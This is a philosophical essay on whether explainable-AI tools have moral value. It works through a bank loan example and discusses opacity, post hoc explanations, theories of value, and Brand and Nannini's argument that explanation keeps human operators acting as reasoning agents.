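# The Moral Value of AI Explanation Tools as Interlocutors in Human Decisions

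## Opaque models, explanation tools and the people who use them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. It is needed because many current systems are opaque, meaning that people, sometimes including the engineers who built them, cannot trace an output back to reasons they can follow. Banks, hospitals and employers use such systems to inform decisions about people, and a common remedy is to add a second piece of software meant to explain the first. These explanation tools range from a bar chart of influential inputs to a chatbot that answers questions.

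Philosophers disagree about the moral value of such a tool. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, hold that it has instrumental value, or value as a means, to the extent that it lets the person using the AI take part in the decision as an interlocutor, someone who can ask for, offer and dispute reasons. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that the explanations these tools produce have no ethical value.

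### A loan application

Suppose the owner of a small bakery applies to borrow 40,000 euros for a second oven. The loan officer has read the accounts and leans towards approving, though she isn't sure, because the bakery makes a steady profit and the owner has little other debt. Then the bank's credit model estimates a 31 per cent chance of default, well above the 15 per cent at which the bank becomes concerned. The model gives no reasons for its estimate. The officer has to approve or refuse the loan, and either way she will have to tell the owner something.

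PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes AI tools that already score borrowers and draft loan memos before bankers decide, often at banks that have not updated their own rules.

She may not know what to make of a score that goes against her own reading. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a parallel case in hiring. A manager ranks a candidate among his top three, but the company's system has left her off its shortlist. The system may have caught something he missed, such as that people with her mix of qualifications soon move on to better jobs. Or it may have a bug, or a bias against women of colour. He cannot tell which, so keeping the candidate and dropping her are equally arbitrary.

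The loan officer faces the same problem. The model may have found a real pattern among small firms that borrow to expand, or the score may reflect something unrelated to whether this owner will repay. The model's track record would help her if it were clearly better than her own. Baum and colleagues accept this, but they point out that the two records may be about equal, and that for some tasks a record is hard to establish. If she simply follows the score, the only reason she can give is that "the AI said so", as Brand and Nannini put it.

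### Why the score comes without grounds

Older AI programs followed rules that people had written, and a patient person could trace the path from input to output. In machine learning, engineers instead supply examples, and a procedure searches for a mathematical function that fits them. For a credit model, each example pairs what the bank knew about a past borrower (x) with whether that borrower repaid the loan (y).

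*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how a neural network works and is trained. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed threshold-like function and passes the answer on. The network's prediction for input x, when its weights are w, is f_w(x). A loss function L measures how far this prediction falls from the actual outcome y, and training looks for the weights that make the average of L(f_w(x), y) over all the past loans as small as possible. It starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them in a direction that reduces the loss. Engineers then test the network on loans that were not used in training. If it predicts those well, the bank starts using it.

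This procedure does not require any individual weight to stand for something a banker would recognise, such as "pays on time". Even programmers who looked at every layer and number in the model would, as Robbins puts it, be lost. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow any single step but there are far too many nodes and connections to get through. It is opaque in principle when no human, whether user or developer, is in a position to understand it.

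Stein and Raidl observe that the designers of a network can watch its entire training and still not understand how it came to have its weights, partly because small differences at the start can grow into large differences at the end. They suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible. A model can also be opaque for the more mundane reason that its developer keeps its workings a trade secret.

A model can be opaque without being a neural network. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose credit model is a gradient-boosted ensemble of several hundred decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and anyone can follow one. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it, and the score is the sum of all their outputs. The officer could read three hundred of these trees in a row and still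 not know why the bakery scored 31 per cent.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The bank could have chosen a model that is readable in itself. Robbins gives a toy example: approve anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month; approve anyone who earns more than 3,000 and has no debt; reject everyone else. The rule is crude, but whoever applies it can say exactly why an applicant failed. Lenders more often use logistic regression, which has the form

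log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (debt ratio) + b₂ × (years in business) + …

where p is the probability of default. Each coefficient b gives the amount by which one input raises or lowers the log-odds of default, and it is the same amount for every applicant.

Such models are still in use. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that logistic regression had become the industry default by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending. The same paper cites a benchmark of 41 prediction methods in which ensembles outperformed it by 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so ensembles ranked three to five more of every hundred such pairs correctly. That improvement is worth real money to a lender, but it is modest.

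The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued on similar grounds that in high-stakes settings a readable model usually gives up little accuracy, and that the burden of proof lies on anyone who says otherwise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* supports her argument with a well-known medical case. A readable model of pneumonia deaths contained the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, but only because doctors had treated them aggressively. People reading the model could spot the rule and see what was wrong with it, whereas an opaque model would have applied the rule to new patients without showing it.

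Rudin's advice has limits. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) favour readable models wherever developers can build them. But they note that for images, free text and large general-purpose models, a simple substitute that performs as well may be very hard to find, or may not exist.

The alternative is to keep the opaque model and explain it post hoc, using a separate method to produce an explanation after the model has given its output. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) stresses that this explanation remains separate from the model that made the prediction. It can therefore be wrong about that model. How accurately an explanation describes what produced the output is usually called its faithfulness. A short decision tree doesn't raise this issue because the tree is its own explanation.

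The officer might get several kinds of explanation for the bakery loan. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the score, such as nine points up for a patchy rental record and three points down for low debt. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods, work this way. A counterfactual, or what-if, explanation gives a change that would have altered the result, for example that the score would have been 14 per cent with two more years of rental history. An explanation by example shows the officer past applicants whom the model scored similarly, and what became of their loans. A conversational assistant answers questions she types in ordinary language. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tries language models as explainers of loan-default predictions.

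Some of these tools are static, meaning that they give her one fixed explanation, such as a printed list of attributions, which she cannot question. Others are interactive, so what they show depends on what she asks, changes or disputes. The same method can take either form. For example, a single what-if sentence in the loan file is static, while a screen on which she can change the rental history and watch the score move is interactive.

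### Who wants the explanation

The officer is the operator, who uses the output to make a decision. The bakery owner is the decision-subject, whom the decision is about. The developers built the model. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts these people by what they know and what they want, and adds a further group of auditors and compliance officers.

| | Knowledge of the domain | Technical knowledge | What they want from an explanation |
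|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Low | High | To analyse, debug and improve the model |
| Operators (bankers, doctors) | High | Low | To use outputs in making decisions |
| Auditors, compliance officers | Medium | Medium | To check fairness, robustness and legal compliance |
| Decision-subjects (customers, patients) | Low | Low | To understand, contest or come to trust a decision |

An explanation that serves one of them may be useless to another. A developer looking for a fault wants technical detail, even if it is messy. The officer has a queue of applications and wants to know whether this score should change her mind about this bakery. The owner wants to know what went wrong and whether he can do anything about it.

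*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. These rules could save the bakery's loan if the rental record belonged to someone else with the same name. They would help less if the data were all correct and the owner wanted to know why they counted against him.

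Dhar and colleagues also think that counterfactuals suit operators and decision-subjects, while LIME, SHAP and the other attribution methods best fit developers and auditors. This is a judgement about design, which they did not test on users. If they are right, the most popular post hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, best fit people other than operators, even though most of the moral argument is about operators.

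### Explaining the score and justifying the refusal

If the attribution list is faithful, and the patchy rental record did raise the score more than anything else, the officer has an explanation of the output but not yet a justification for refusing the loan.

Philosophers of action describe this gap by distinguishing normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because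 her husband sells low-sugar drinks, which would be her motivating reason but would not count in favour of the tax.

If the bank officer reads the list and refuses the loan because of the rental record, the record becomes her motivating reason. Whether it is also a normative reason depends on facts that aren't on the list. The owner may have missed rent payments, which bears on whether he will repay the bank, or he may have a gap in his record because he lived with his parents for three years, which has little bearing on it. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A proxy is an input that carries information about something else, in this case something the lender should not use, such as race. So the factor that best explains a score may be one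 the officer should ignore.

The officer can also be wrong about the facts. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believed in it explains his act, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts explanatory reasons as a third kind. An officer makes a similar but less serious mistake if she refuses the bakery because an inaccurate explanation led her to think that rental arrears drove the score.

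A decision can also be justified without being explained. If the accounts had shown loan repayments larger than the bakery's monthly profit, that would have been a good reason to refuse the loan, whatever went on inside the model. Babic and colleagues draw a comparison with an appeals judge, who assesses whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound and does not try to uncover the trial judge's private motives. They conclude that people subject to automated decisions would gain more from a right to justification than from a right to explanation.

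All this assumes that one can speak of a model's reasons. Brand and Nannini hold that explanations give the operator the "motivating reasons" behind a prediction, and the operator then judges whether they are good ones. But a credit model presumably has no view of what counts in favour of anything. Baum and colleagues therefore use the term in a thinner, functional sense, for the information that played a certain role in determining the output, with no awareness implied. Even this sense may not fit some systems. They allow that a network might have no decision process in the relevant sense, or one too complicated for people to grasp, though they add that the reasons people give for their own actions are often simplifications too. Babic and colleagues take the harsher view that post hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but ordinarily fail to, because the customer receives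 a rationalisation built from a different, simpler model.

On the most favorable reading, an explanation tool gives the loan officer considerations, and she has to judge whether they are any good. The tool's moral value might lie only in its results, such as sounder loans and fewer unfair refusals, or it might have some value that would be missing even if the bank got the same results another way. Does it matter that she can question the tool, or would a well-made fixed list support her reasoning just as well?

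## What it means for an explanation to be valuable in itself or as a means

Suppose the bank could make sounder loans and fewer unfair refusals without explaining any scores. Whether it would have lost anything depends on what kind of value the explanations had. Philosophers use "valuable in itself" to mean several different things, so the phrase is not much help here.

### Kinds of value

A thing has instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about, and final value if it is good for its own sake. The officer's password to the credit system presumably has only instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference with a chain of questions about why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. Eventually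 the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing is good for its own sake.

Intrinsic value, in the strict sense, is the value a thing has because of its internal properties alone. Extrinsic value depends at least partly on the thing's relations to other things. Many writers treat "intrinsic" and "final" as synonyms, but Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that they should not, because whether a thing is good for its own sake is a separate question from whether it has its value in itself or gets it from elsewhere. Langton (2007) sums up the complaint by saying that moral philosophy has got into a mess by ignoring this difference.

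Merging the two questions leads to the sort of mistake Korsgaard has in mind, such as concluding that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. By the same reasoning, an explanation that is worthless unless somebody understands it must be a mere means to understanding. It may be a mere means, but the fact that its value depends on being understood doesn't show that.

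Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give examples of things that people value for their own sake because of their relation to something else. One is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which a perfect copy would not match in value. They argue that her admirers don't simply find the dress useful for some purpose, such as feeling connected to her. They compare it with a wilderness that no human has touched, which can keep its value even for people who could never visit it. They leave open whether the admirers are right, and claim only that this way of valuing a thing makes sense and is not instrumental.

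They also discuss Korsgaard's examples of mink coats, handsome china and enamelled frying pans. People may value these partly for their own sakes, but only on condition that they are useful. On this account, a beautiful pan with a hole in it loses both its usefulness and the value it had for its own sake.

An explanation of the bakery's score could hardly have intrinsic value in the strict sense. The sentence "the patchy rental record added nine points" is informative only if it is true of the model, and that depends on the sentence's relation to the model. A broken tool could print the same sentence about a score that had nothing to do with rent. The philosopher Nathan Colaner argues that explainable AI is intrinsically valuable, but his claim is more plausible as a claim about final value.

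Constitutive value is the value a thing has as a part of something valuable, rather than as a cause of it. Buying a ticket helps to cause a good evening at the concert hall, whereas hearing the notes is part of it. In "The Ideal", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asks what the emotion proper to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth in someone who was conscious of none of its notes. An explanation might have constitutive value if giving and weighing reasons is part of what makes a decision a good one. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) adds the question of whether a thing is what one ultimately cares about or contributes value to something larger. The officer could think that explaining the refusal to the baker matters in its own right, and still do it for the baker's sake.

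### The software, the act and the understanding

People who discuss the value of explainable AI may mean the software, the act of explaining, or the understanding that someone gains. Each can exist without the next. The software can be on the bank's server while nobody is explaining anything, and the officer can read a good explanation without understanding any of it.

Robinson (2024), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, defines explaining as communicating information that enables an audience to reach a justified understanding. Merely feeling that one understands is not enough. Of the three, understanding has perhaps the easiest claim to final value. It appears on the philosopher William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. But if the officer's understanding is good for its own sake, that makes the software valuable only as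 a means, just as hearing from an old friend may be good for its own sake without making the telephone so.

Robinson holds that some acts of explaining have non-instrumental value, because they show respect or because the explainer acts for the right reasons, and that AI cannot perform such acts. If so, the chart on the officer's screen may be valuable only as a source of information, even if the bank owes the baker an explanation.

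The choice of bearer affects whether the value counts as intrinsic. Value theorists often attribute value to a state of affairs instead of an object, a move that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject. On this proposal, the fact that Diana's dress exists has value, rather than the dress itself. The relation to Diana is then part of what has value, so the value is intrinsic. They reply that this gets the dependence backwards, since the dress's existence matters only because the dress does. The move seems less forced for explanations. "The officer truthfully tells the baker why she refused" already describes an event involving two people and a model, and that event is at least as natural a candidate for value as the words she uses.

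### Two thought experiments

In the replacement test, we imagine removing an explanation while keeping all its effects. If nothing of value is lost, the explanation was only a means. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) offers a more practical version of the test by asking why people who demand explanations want them rather than something else that would serve the same purpose.

Suppose a loan officer at one bank reads a faithful explanation of the bakery's score and approves the loan. At a second bank, the officer reads no explanation, but a hidden nudge in the software leads her to the same decision with the same confidence. The bakery's owner is just as relieved and makes the same repayments. If the second bank lacks nothing of value, the explanation at the first was valuable only as a means.

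It is hard to decide what the test should hold fixed. Understanding is an effect of a successful explanation, so if the officer at the second bank understands nothing, a sense that something is missing may be about her understanding rather than the explaining. To test the explaining alone, one has to imagine that she comes to understand the score some other way, such as by waking up one morning knowing how the model reached it. Also, if being explained is part of what makes a refusal respectful, nobody can remove the explanation and keep the refusal respectful, so the test can reveal a loss without revealing whether the explanation had final or constitutive value. Finally, people are bad at imagining that effects stay the same. Someone who objects to the second bank may just suspect, reasonably, that a bank that nudges its staff will do badly.

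In Moore's isolation test, one finds out whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining that it existed quite alone and asking whether its existence would be good. Moore thought this would stop people from treating whatever they cannot do without as good in itself. In a piece of his own, Brand calls explainable AI "a necessary input to meaningful human control". Even if he is right, being necessary for something valuable does not make explainable AI valuable in itself, and Brand claims only instrumental worth for it.

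Moore also warned against neglecting what he called organic unities. He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so a part that is worthless alone may still matter a great deal to the whole. This limits what his own test can establish. An explanation that existed alone would explain nothing and be addressed to nobody, so it naturally seems worthless. The dress would seem worthless too in a universe without Diana, as would the frying pan in a universe without food. The replacement test works better for the pan, because we would miss something if it were replaced with an ugly one that fried equally well.

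According to the encyclopedia, Roderick Chisholm first used a version of the isolation test that imagines the valuable thing as the only thing in existence. He later moved to a less demanding version, in which one considers a state of affairs as such, without regard to its circumstances or consequences, and asks what attitude toward it would be fitting. This is much easier to do with an officer telling a baker the truth about a refusal than with a bar chart.

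### Three hard cases

Suppose the bank's software writes and files a faithful explanation of every score, but nobody ever reads any of them. Under Robinson's definition, nobody has explained anything, because no information has reached an audience. Nobody has gained any understanding either, so there is only the software and an accurate text.

Anyone who thinks an unread explanation is still valuable can appeal to Moore. In *Hedonism*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he imagines a world of mountains, sunsets and stars and another that is one heap of filth, neither of which anyone can ever see. He still thinks it better that the beautiful one should exist. An unread explanation might similarly add some small value just by being accurate. But *The Ideal* calls the value of unseen beauty negligible beside that of the consciousness of beauty, and accuracy about a credit score is less likely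 than a sunset to be valuable in itself. The file does have some instrumental value if someone might need it, as a fire extinguisher does in a building that never burns. If nobody could ever need it, it is hard to see what the bank would lose by deleting it.

Now suppose the tool attributes the score to the owner's rental record, when the model was actually responding to the bakery's postcode. The officer phones the owner and learns that the gap in his record is from when he lived with his parents. She disregards the score and approves the loan, which he repays. She would also have disregarded the score and approved the loan if the tool had correctly named the postcode. The false explanation was a successful means in this case, but it might not be for the next applicant, so we have to judge a tool's instrumental value over many cases, including those where a false explanation leads to a bad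 decision.

Something of value may have been missing even on the lucky occasion. Moore agreed that seeing beauty in a thing that has none is somehow inferior to seeing beauty that is there. But he distinguished admiring what is really ugly from crediting an object with beautiful qualities it lacks. The second is a mistake of fact, and he allowed that a great deal of good survives it. The officer made this kind of mistake. She reasoned sensibly about a ground the model had not used, so her reasoning still had whatever value sensible reasoning has. But anyone who says nothing was missing must also say that a true understanding of the score would have had no value in itself.

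In the last case, the bank wrongly refused the loan, and a year later the officer rings the owner to apologise. She tells him that she trusted a score she should have questioned, and explains why the score was mistaken. He has closed the bakery and taken a job he likes. He thanks her politely, feels no different and never thinks of the call again. Suppose the call doesn't change her either. Many people would still say that she did something worth doing, and that the apology would have been worth less without the reasons. If they are right, the reasons have constitutive value as part of the apology. A sceptic will answer that apologies usually mend relations and prevent repeated mistakes, and that people approve of them out of habit even when they do neither. It is difficult to rule this out from the example alone.

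Either way, the case gives little reason to think the software is valuable in itself. If an automated letter with the same words would not have had the same value, the value lay in her act of explaining. The tool contributed by letting her give the true reason instead of a guess.

### Explainability as a means

Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explanation needs and ethical demands* that explainability is a means to certain ends and not a value in itself, because explanations are not always useful, appropriate or demanded. They reject the idea that good AI is simply explainable AI. They group the ends into four kinds. Functional ends concern the development of a system, as when an engineer uses an explanation to find a bug. Epistemic ends belong to research that uses AI to produce knowledge. Economic ends include keeping users satisfied once a product is on sale. The fourth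 kind covers ethical, political and legal demands, such as complying with a code or a statute.

Distinguishing these ends casts doubt on some familiar inferences from success at one to success at another. An explanation screen may make the bank's officers happier with their software, which is an economic success, without making any refusal easier to contest. An attribution method that helps an engineer find a fault serves a functional end, but it may not help a baker.

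Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024), in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, hold that explainability is a disposition of a whole arrangement of people and technology, which has to be realised in practices of explaining. It is neither a trait of the technical artefact nor a property of a single decision. Two banks could install the same attribution software, such as SHAP, but give their officers different working conditions. At the first, officers have twenty minutes for a file and may overrule the model, while at the second they have two minutes and may not. On this view, the first bank's lending may be explainable and the second's not. If so, it makes no sense to ask how much SHAP is worth independently of the arrangement in which it is used.

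This seems right about the software, but it gives less support to the claim that explainability is *only* a means, because practices can have final or constitutive value, and apologising arguably does. Explanations are sometimes useless or unwanted, but that shows only that their value is conditional. Korsgaard's pans also have conditional value, and they are still valued for their own sake.

Whether or not explanations are valuable in themselves, most explanations in banks and hospitals are meant to achieve something, and a means-end account of explainable AI offers a way to check whether they can. It borrows from epistemology the rule that, given an end concerning what someone knows or understands, one ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. For an explanation tool, the end has two components, the topic (what needs explaining) and the stakeholder (to whom). The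 means is the method, such as LIME or a counterfactual. There is usually also a further goal, such as letting people contest decisions. An explanation can therefore fail because it doesn't explain the topic to the stakeholder, or because it explains the topic well but doesn't serve the further goal.

The bakery's counterfactual explanation illustrates the second failure. With two more years of rental history, the score would have been 14 per cent. This clearly shows the owner how the model's output depends on one input, and it may help him contest the refusal, but it is a much worse guide to getting the loan next time. The calculation adds two years of rent and holds everything else fixed, whereas paying that rent would reduce his savings, and his debts and profits would change too. LIME may fail earlier, at the first point, because an officer with no mathematical training may get little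 use from a local approximation of the model. Both failures come from choosing a method for the wrong purpose or person, and neither shows that the method is bad in general.

### How much a mere means can matter

Something valuable only as a means can still be important. Moore held that freedom has no value in itself, though he conceded that perhaps nothing very good could exist without it. Most of what hospitals buy is also valuable only as a means. The value of a means depends on its results and on the available alternatives.

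At a hypothetical bank, loan officers get 60 of every 1,000 decisions wrong when working alone and 45 wrong with an explanation tool. Preventing those fifteen mistakes matters a lot if each one would close a bakery or leave someone with a debt he can't repay. If a one-page checklist would reduce the mistakes to 48, the tool would be as useful as before, but replacing it with the checklist would add only three mistakes. If the explanations made officers so trusting that they got 70 decisions wrong, the tool would have negative value, even if the bank had sincerely bought it for ethical reasons.

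Researchers have to measure these numbers because they can't be worked out from the concept of an explanation. Experiments that have tried to do so report that some tools help and others fail. The ethical literature has often skipped this measurement. Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024) observe in *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research* that research on explanation tools frequently claims to be ethically relevant, but little work has examined whether rigorous analysis supports that claim.

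People who believe that explanations have final value also need evidence if that value is conditional, as a frying pan's is. An explanation that misinforms its reader, or that she can't follow, may lose its final value along with its usefulness. Claims about constitutive value need evidence too. Brand and Nannini say that explainable AI helps sustain a reciprocal relationship between the people whom AI systems affect. "Helps sustain" sounds causal, which would make the value instrumental. But if taking part in a decision partly consists of asking for reasons and weighing them, then some of the value they describe would be better called constitutive. Someone would still have to find out whether the officer does ask for reasons and weigh them, because an officer who clicks past the explanation to get to the next file isn't taking part in the decision.

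## The argument that explanation keeps the human operator a reasoning agent

Brand and Nannini reach their claim about instrumental value through a theory of moral duty, and they discuss explanation tools only towards the end. They begin with duties that one person owes to another. The baker's right to fair treatment of his application and the loan officer's duty to treat it fairly are the same relation, described from each side.

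### The argument in steps

Brand and Nannini follow the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard in holding that a genuine duty has authority over both the person making a demand and the person receiving it. In Korsgaard's example, one person can make demands on another in the name of French law only if that law applies to them both. Brand and Nannini's own example closely resembles the bakery case. A small business owner applies for a loan and demands that the bank employee judge his application on merit. For this to be more than his personal preference, he must concede that she could demand the same of him if their roles were reversed.

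Brand and Nannini presented their paper at a workshop in December 2023, and they move quickly through some of what follows. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Moral duties hold between agents who share reasons with each other and who could, in thought, exchange roles.
2. An AI system cannot share reasons or exchange roles in this way, so the duties in an AI-assisted decision still hold between the people involved.
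3. To carry out such a duty, the operator has to act as an agent, which means knowing the reasons for what she does and making them her own.
4. An operator who endorses an opaque model's output without knowing its grounds does not do this. She acts as the model's instrument, and can say only that the AI said so.
5. An explanation tool supplies the grounds, which she can then adopt or reject.
6. So explanation tools have instrumental moral value to the extent that they help her do this.

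The idea of agency in step 3 comes from Korsgaard and Harry Frankfurt. Someone who exercises agency in giving money to a friend sees that the friend is in need and recognises that helping friends in need is important. In the same way, a bank employee exercises agency when she looks at an applicant's income and debts and lends because they fit her principle of lending only to people who can repay. If she simply follows a recommendation that comes without an explanation, she doesn't compare the facts with her principle.

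The words "to the extent" make the conclusion a matter of degree. A tool that gives the officer false grounds, or grounds she can't follow, earns little or no credit. The conclusion also assumes that the bank is already using an opaque model. Brand and Nannini describe explainable AI as part of our moral duties, but their argument supports a slightly different duty, not to leave operators ignorant of the grounds for what they endorse. A bank could fulfil that duty by going back to a readable model.

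### Who the interlocutor is

Brand and Nannini describe the human operator, not the explanation tool, as the interlocutor. In their view, explanation tools have value because they let her "genuinely interact with the decision-process as an interlocutor".

Other writers come close to the stronger idea that the tool itself is a party to the exchange. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for large language models, holds that well-designed explainability turns AI from a black-box oracle into a "participatory partner", where the model presents its rationale and the human criticises it and adjusts the result. Brand and Nannini can't say this without giving up step 2, because many explanation tools are themselves AI systems and the others are simpler software with even less claim to share reasons. Brand and Nannini also deny that explainable AI has any normative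 character of its own.

This leaves the question of whom the interlocutor is talking to. Brand and Nannini describe the operator as interacting with the system, but on their account the system cannot share reasons with her. The baker is a better candidate. When he asks why the bank is refusing him, the officer can mention his rental record, he can reply that he was living with his parents, and she can reconsider. The tool has then prepared her for a conversation with a person, which fits Brand and Nannini's concern with reciprocity between human beings.

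On this weaker reading, a printed list might be enough, provided it is accurate and the operator understands it. None of the six steps requires that she be able to question the tool. A moral case for interactive tools needs a further argument, which might be that people weigh grounds better when they can ask about them, or that a machine can be an interlocutor.

### Do duties depend on changing places?

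A paediatrician has duties to newborn babies even though they cannot exchange reasons with her. Korsgaard accepts that her account of reciprocal duties does not work for children or other animals, and Brand and Nannini acknowledge this in a footnote. They answer that AI always replaces a fully rational adult in a position of authority, such as a bank employee, so these marginal cases don't matter here.

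That may be a good reason not to treat a credit model like a child, but it doesn't help when the child is the decision-subject. If the paediatrician uses an opaque model to choose a dose, she needs to know its grounds at least as much as the loan officer does, even though her patient cannot share reasons with her. Brand and Nannini could respond by weakening the requirement, perhaps so that only the person who owes a duty must be able to act for reasons. The rest of the argument concerns the operator's agency, so it would survive this change, but it would no longer depend much on role reversal.

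Other moral theories lead to a similar duty. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina argues that people who use an AI output in a moral decision have an obligation to evaluate it as a reason for acting. She allows that they might owe this to those who depend on the decision, because they are vulnerable to it; to everyone who counts morally, on the Kantian ground that moral principles are universal; or to themselves, as the British philosopher F. H. Bradley thought was true of all duties.

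Consequentialists, who judge decisions by their results, will be harder to satisfy. In 2025, Sass raised an objection of this kind to Brand's later work on duties and human decision-making. According to the PhilPeople abstract of Brand's reply, Sass argues that algorithms may do better than people even at fairness and compassion, and that human-centred communication could address Brand's humanistic concerns without giving people discretion over the decision. A bank could then let the model decide and employ someone kind and well informed to talk to applicants.

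Brand has since gone well beyond the 2023 paper. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, in Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Joshua Brand* (2026), he claims that explainability has the "deeper value" of sustaining the relations of duty and right on which all other outcomes depend, including efficiency and accuracy. This is hard to accept as it stands, since a model can predict defaults accurately whether or not anyone owes anyone an explanation. Brand may mean that accuracy matters morally only because banks owe their applicants correct treatment. But Sass could agree and still give the decision to whichever party treats applicants correctly more often.

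### Does it matter whether the machine is an agent?

Brand and Nannini are firm that AI will never be humans' equal in the relevant sense. Machines do not justify their actions by moral norms as people do. They also do not face death or insecurity, which shape how people reason about their conduct. A credit model that assesses loan applications, for example, can never be in the position of needing a loan.

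*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) offers a partial counterargument by pointing out that one can describe the same system at different levels. A human being can be described as a system of neurons and electrochemical signals, yet few people conclude that she has no goals. The paper argues that some AI systems may likewise be easiest to understand in terms of "beliefs" and "goals". It adds that the wish for explainable AI might favour building systems that people can understand this way. If so, a push for better explanations would produce AI systems that look more like agents.

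Such a system might still have no stake in fair lending, and having a stake is closer to what Brand and Nannini care about. They already accept that AI systems are agents in a thin sense, taken from the philosopher James Moor, because these systems do what a human agent would do in a morally important setting.

Not much of the argument depends on this dispute. An officer who refuses a loan because the bank's regional director said so, with no idea why, is acting as the director's instrument. If the credit model were as much an agent as the director, an officer who deferred to it in the same way would still be acting as an instrument. The premise about machines matters mainly because, if it is true, the officer cannot pass her duty to the model.

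### Trusting a laboratory test

A doctor receives a laboratory result showing that a patient's potassium is dangerously high. She does not know how the analyser works, but she starts treatment at once because potassium at that level can stop the heart. It would be odd to call her an instrument of the analyser. Her reason for treating the patient is that his potassium is too high, and her reason for believing this is that the laboratory is reliable. If a colleague asks how she knows, she can reasonably cite the lab result.

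Philosophers call this kind of reliance on what others tell us testimony, and most of what anyone knows depends on it. It is a problem for step 4, because someone can lack knowledge of an output's grounds and still have a reason to act on it. Brand and Nannini's bank employee has the principle of lending only to people who can repay. A reliable estimate that an applicant has a 31 per cent chance of default is directly relevant to that principle. If she refuses the loan because of that estimate, she has reasoned from a fact and a principle to a decision, without knowing how the estimate was produced.

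One might reply that the doctor knows more about her test than the officer knows about her model. The doctor knows that potassium reads falsely high if red blood cells burst in the sample, and that she can take another sample if the result looks wrong. Babushkina gives an example in which this kind of knowledge is missing. Someone must decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see, based only on an AI system's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow, and it classifies by the snow. It may therefore classify a wolf standing on grass as a dog, and she may take the wolf home to her children.

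This shows that a success rate is of little use to someone who doesn't know which cases it covers. However, the bank could tell the officer which kinds of borrower the model handles badly without explaining any individual score. Babushkina goes further. She thinks a responsible decision-maker should never use AI without some additional way of checking the truth, because nothing guarantees that the system will classify a new case correctly. But a potassium test isn't guaranteed to be correct either, and some patients would die if doctors waited for a guarantee before treating them.

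A different reply is that a person takes responsibility for human testimony. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. The head of a laboratory takes responsibility for its results. If the bank's validation team does the same for the credit model, the officer may be entitled to rely on the score. In that case, the score needs someone responsible for it to count as a reason, but it may not need an explanation.

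The philosopher Koskinen, writing about AI in science, thinks no one can responsibly stand behind a system they don't understand, because trust requires that someone be able to describe on request the basis of a classification. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees, partly because he thinks Koskinen overlooks how similar human opacity is to that of AI. This seems fair, since an experienced lender may be right that an application looks wrong without being able to say why, and her bank may still stand behind her judgement.

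So step 4 is too strong, but it is partly right. Without an explanation, the officer has trouble combining the score with what she knows. She has noticed that the baker has little other debt. If the model has already taken this into account, she shouldn't count it again. If it hasn't, her own estimate of the risk should be lower than 31 per cent. She can't tell which is the case from the score alone. The doctor seldom has this difficulty, because a potassium reading is a single measurement and doesn't already include the patient's history.

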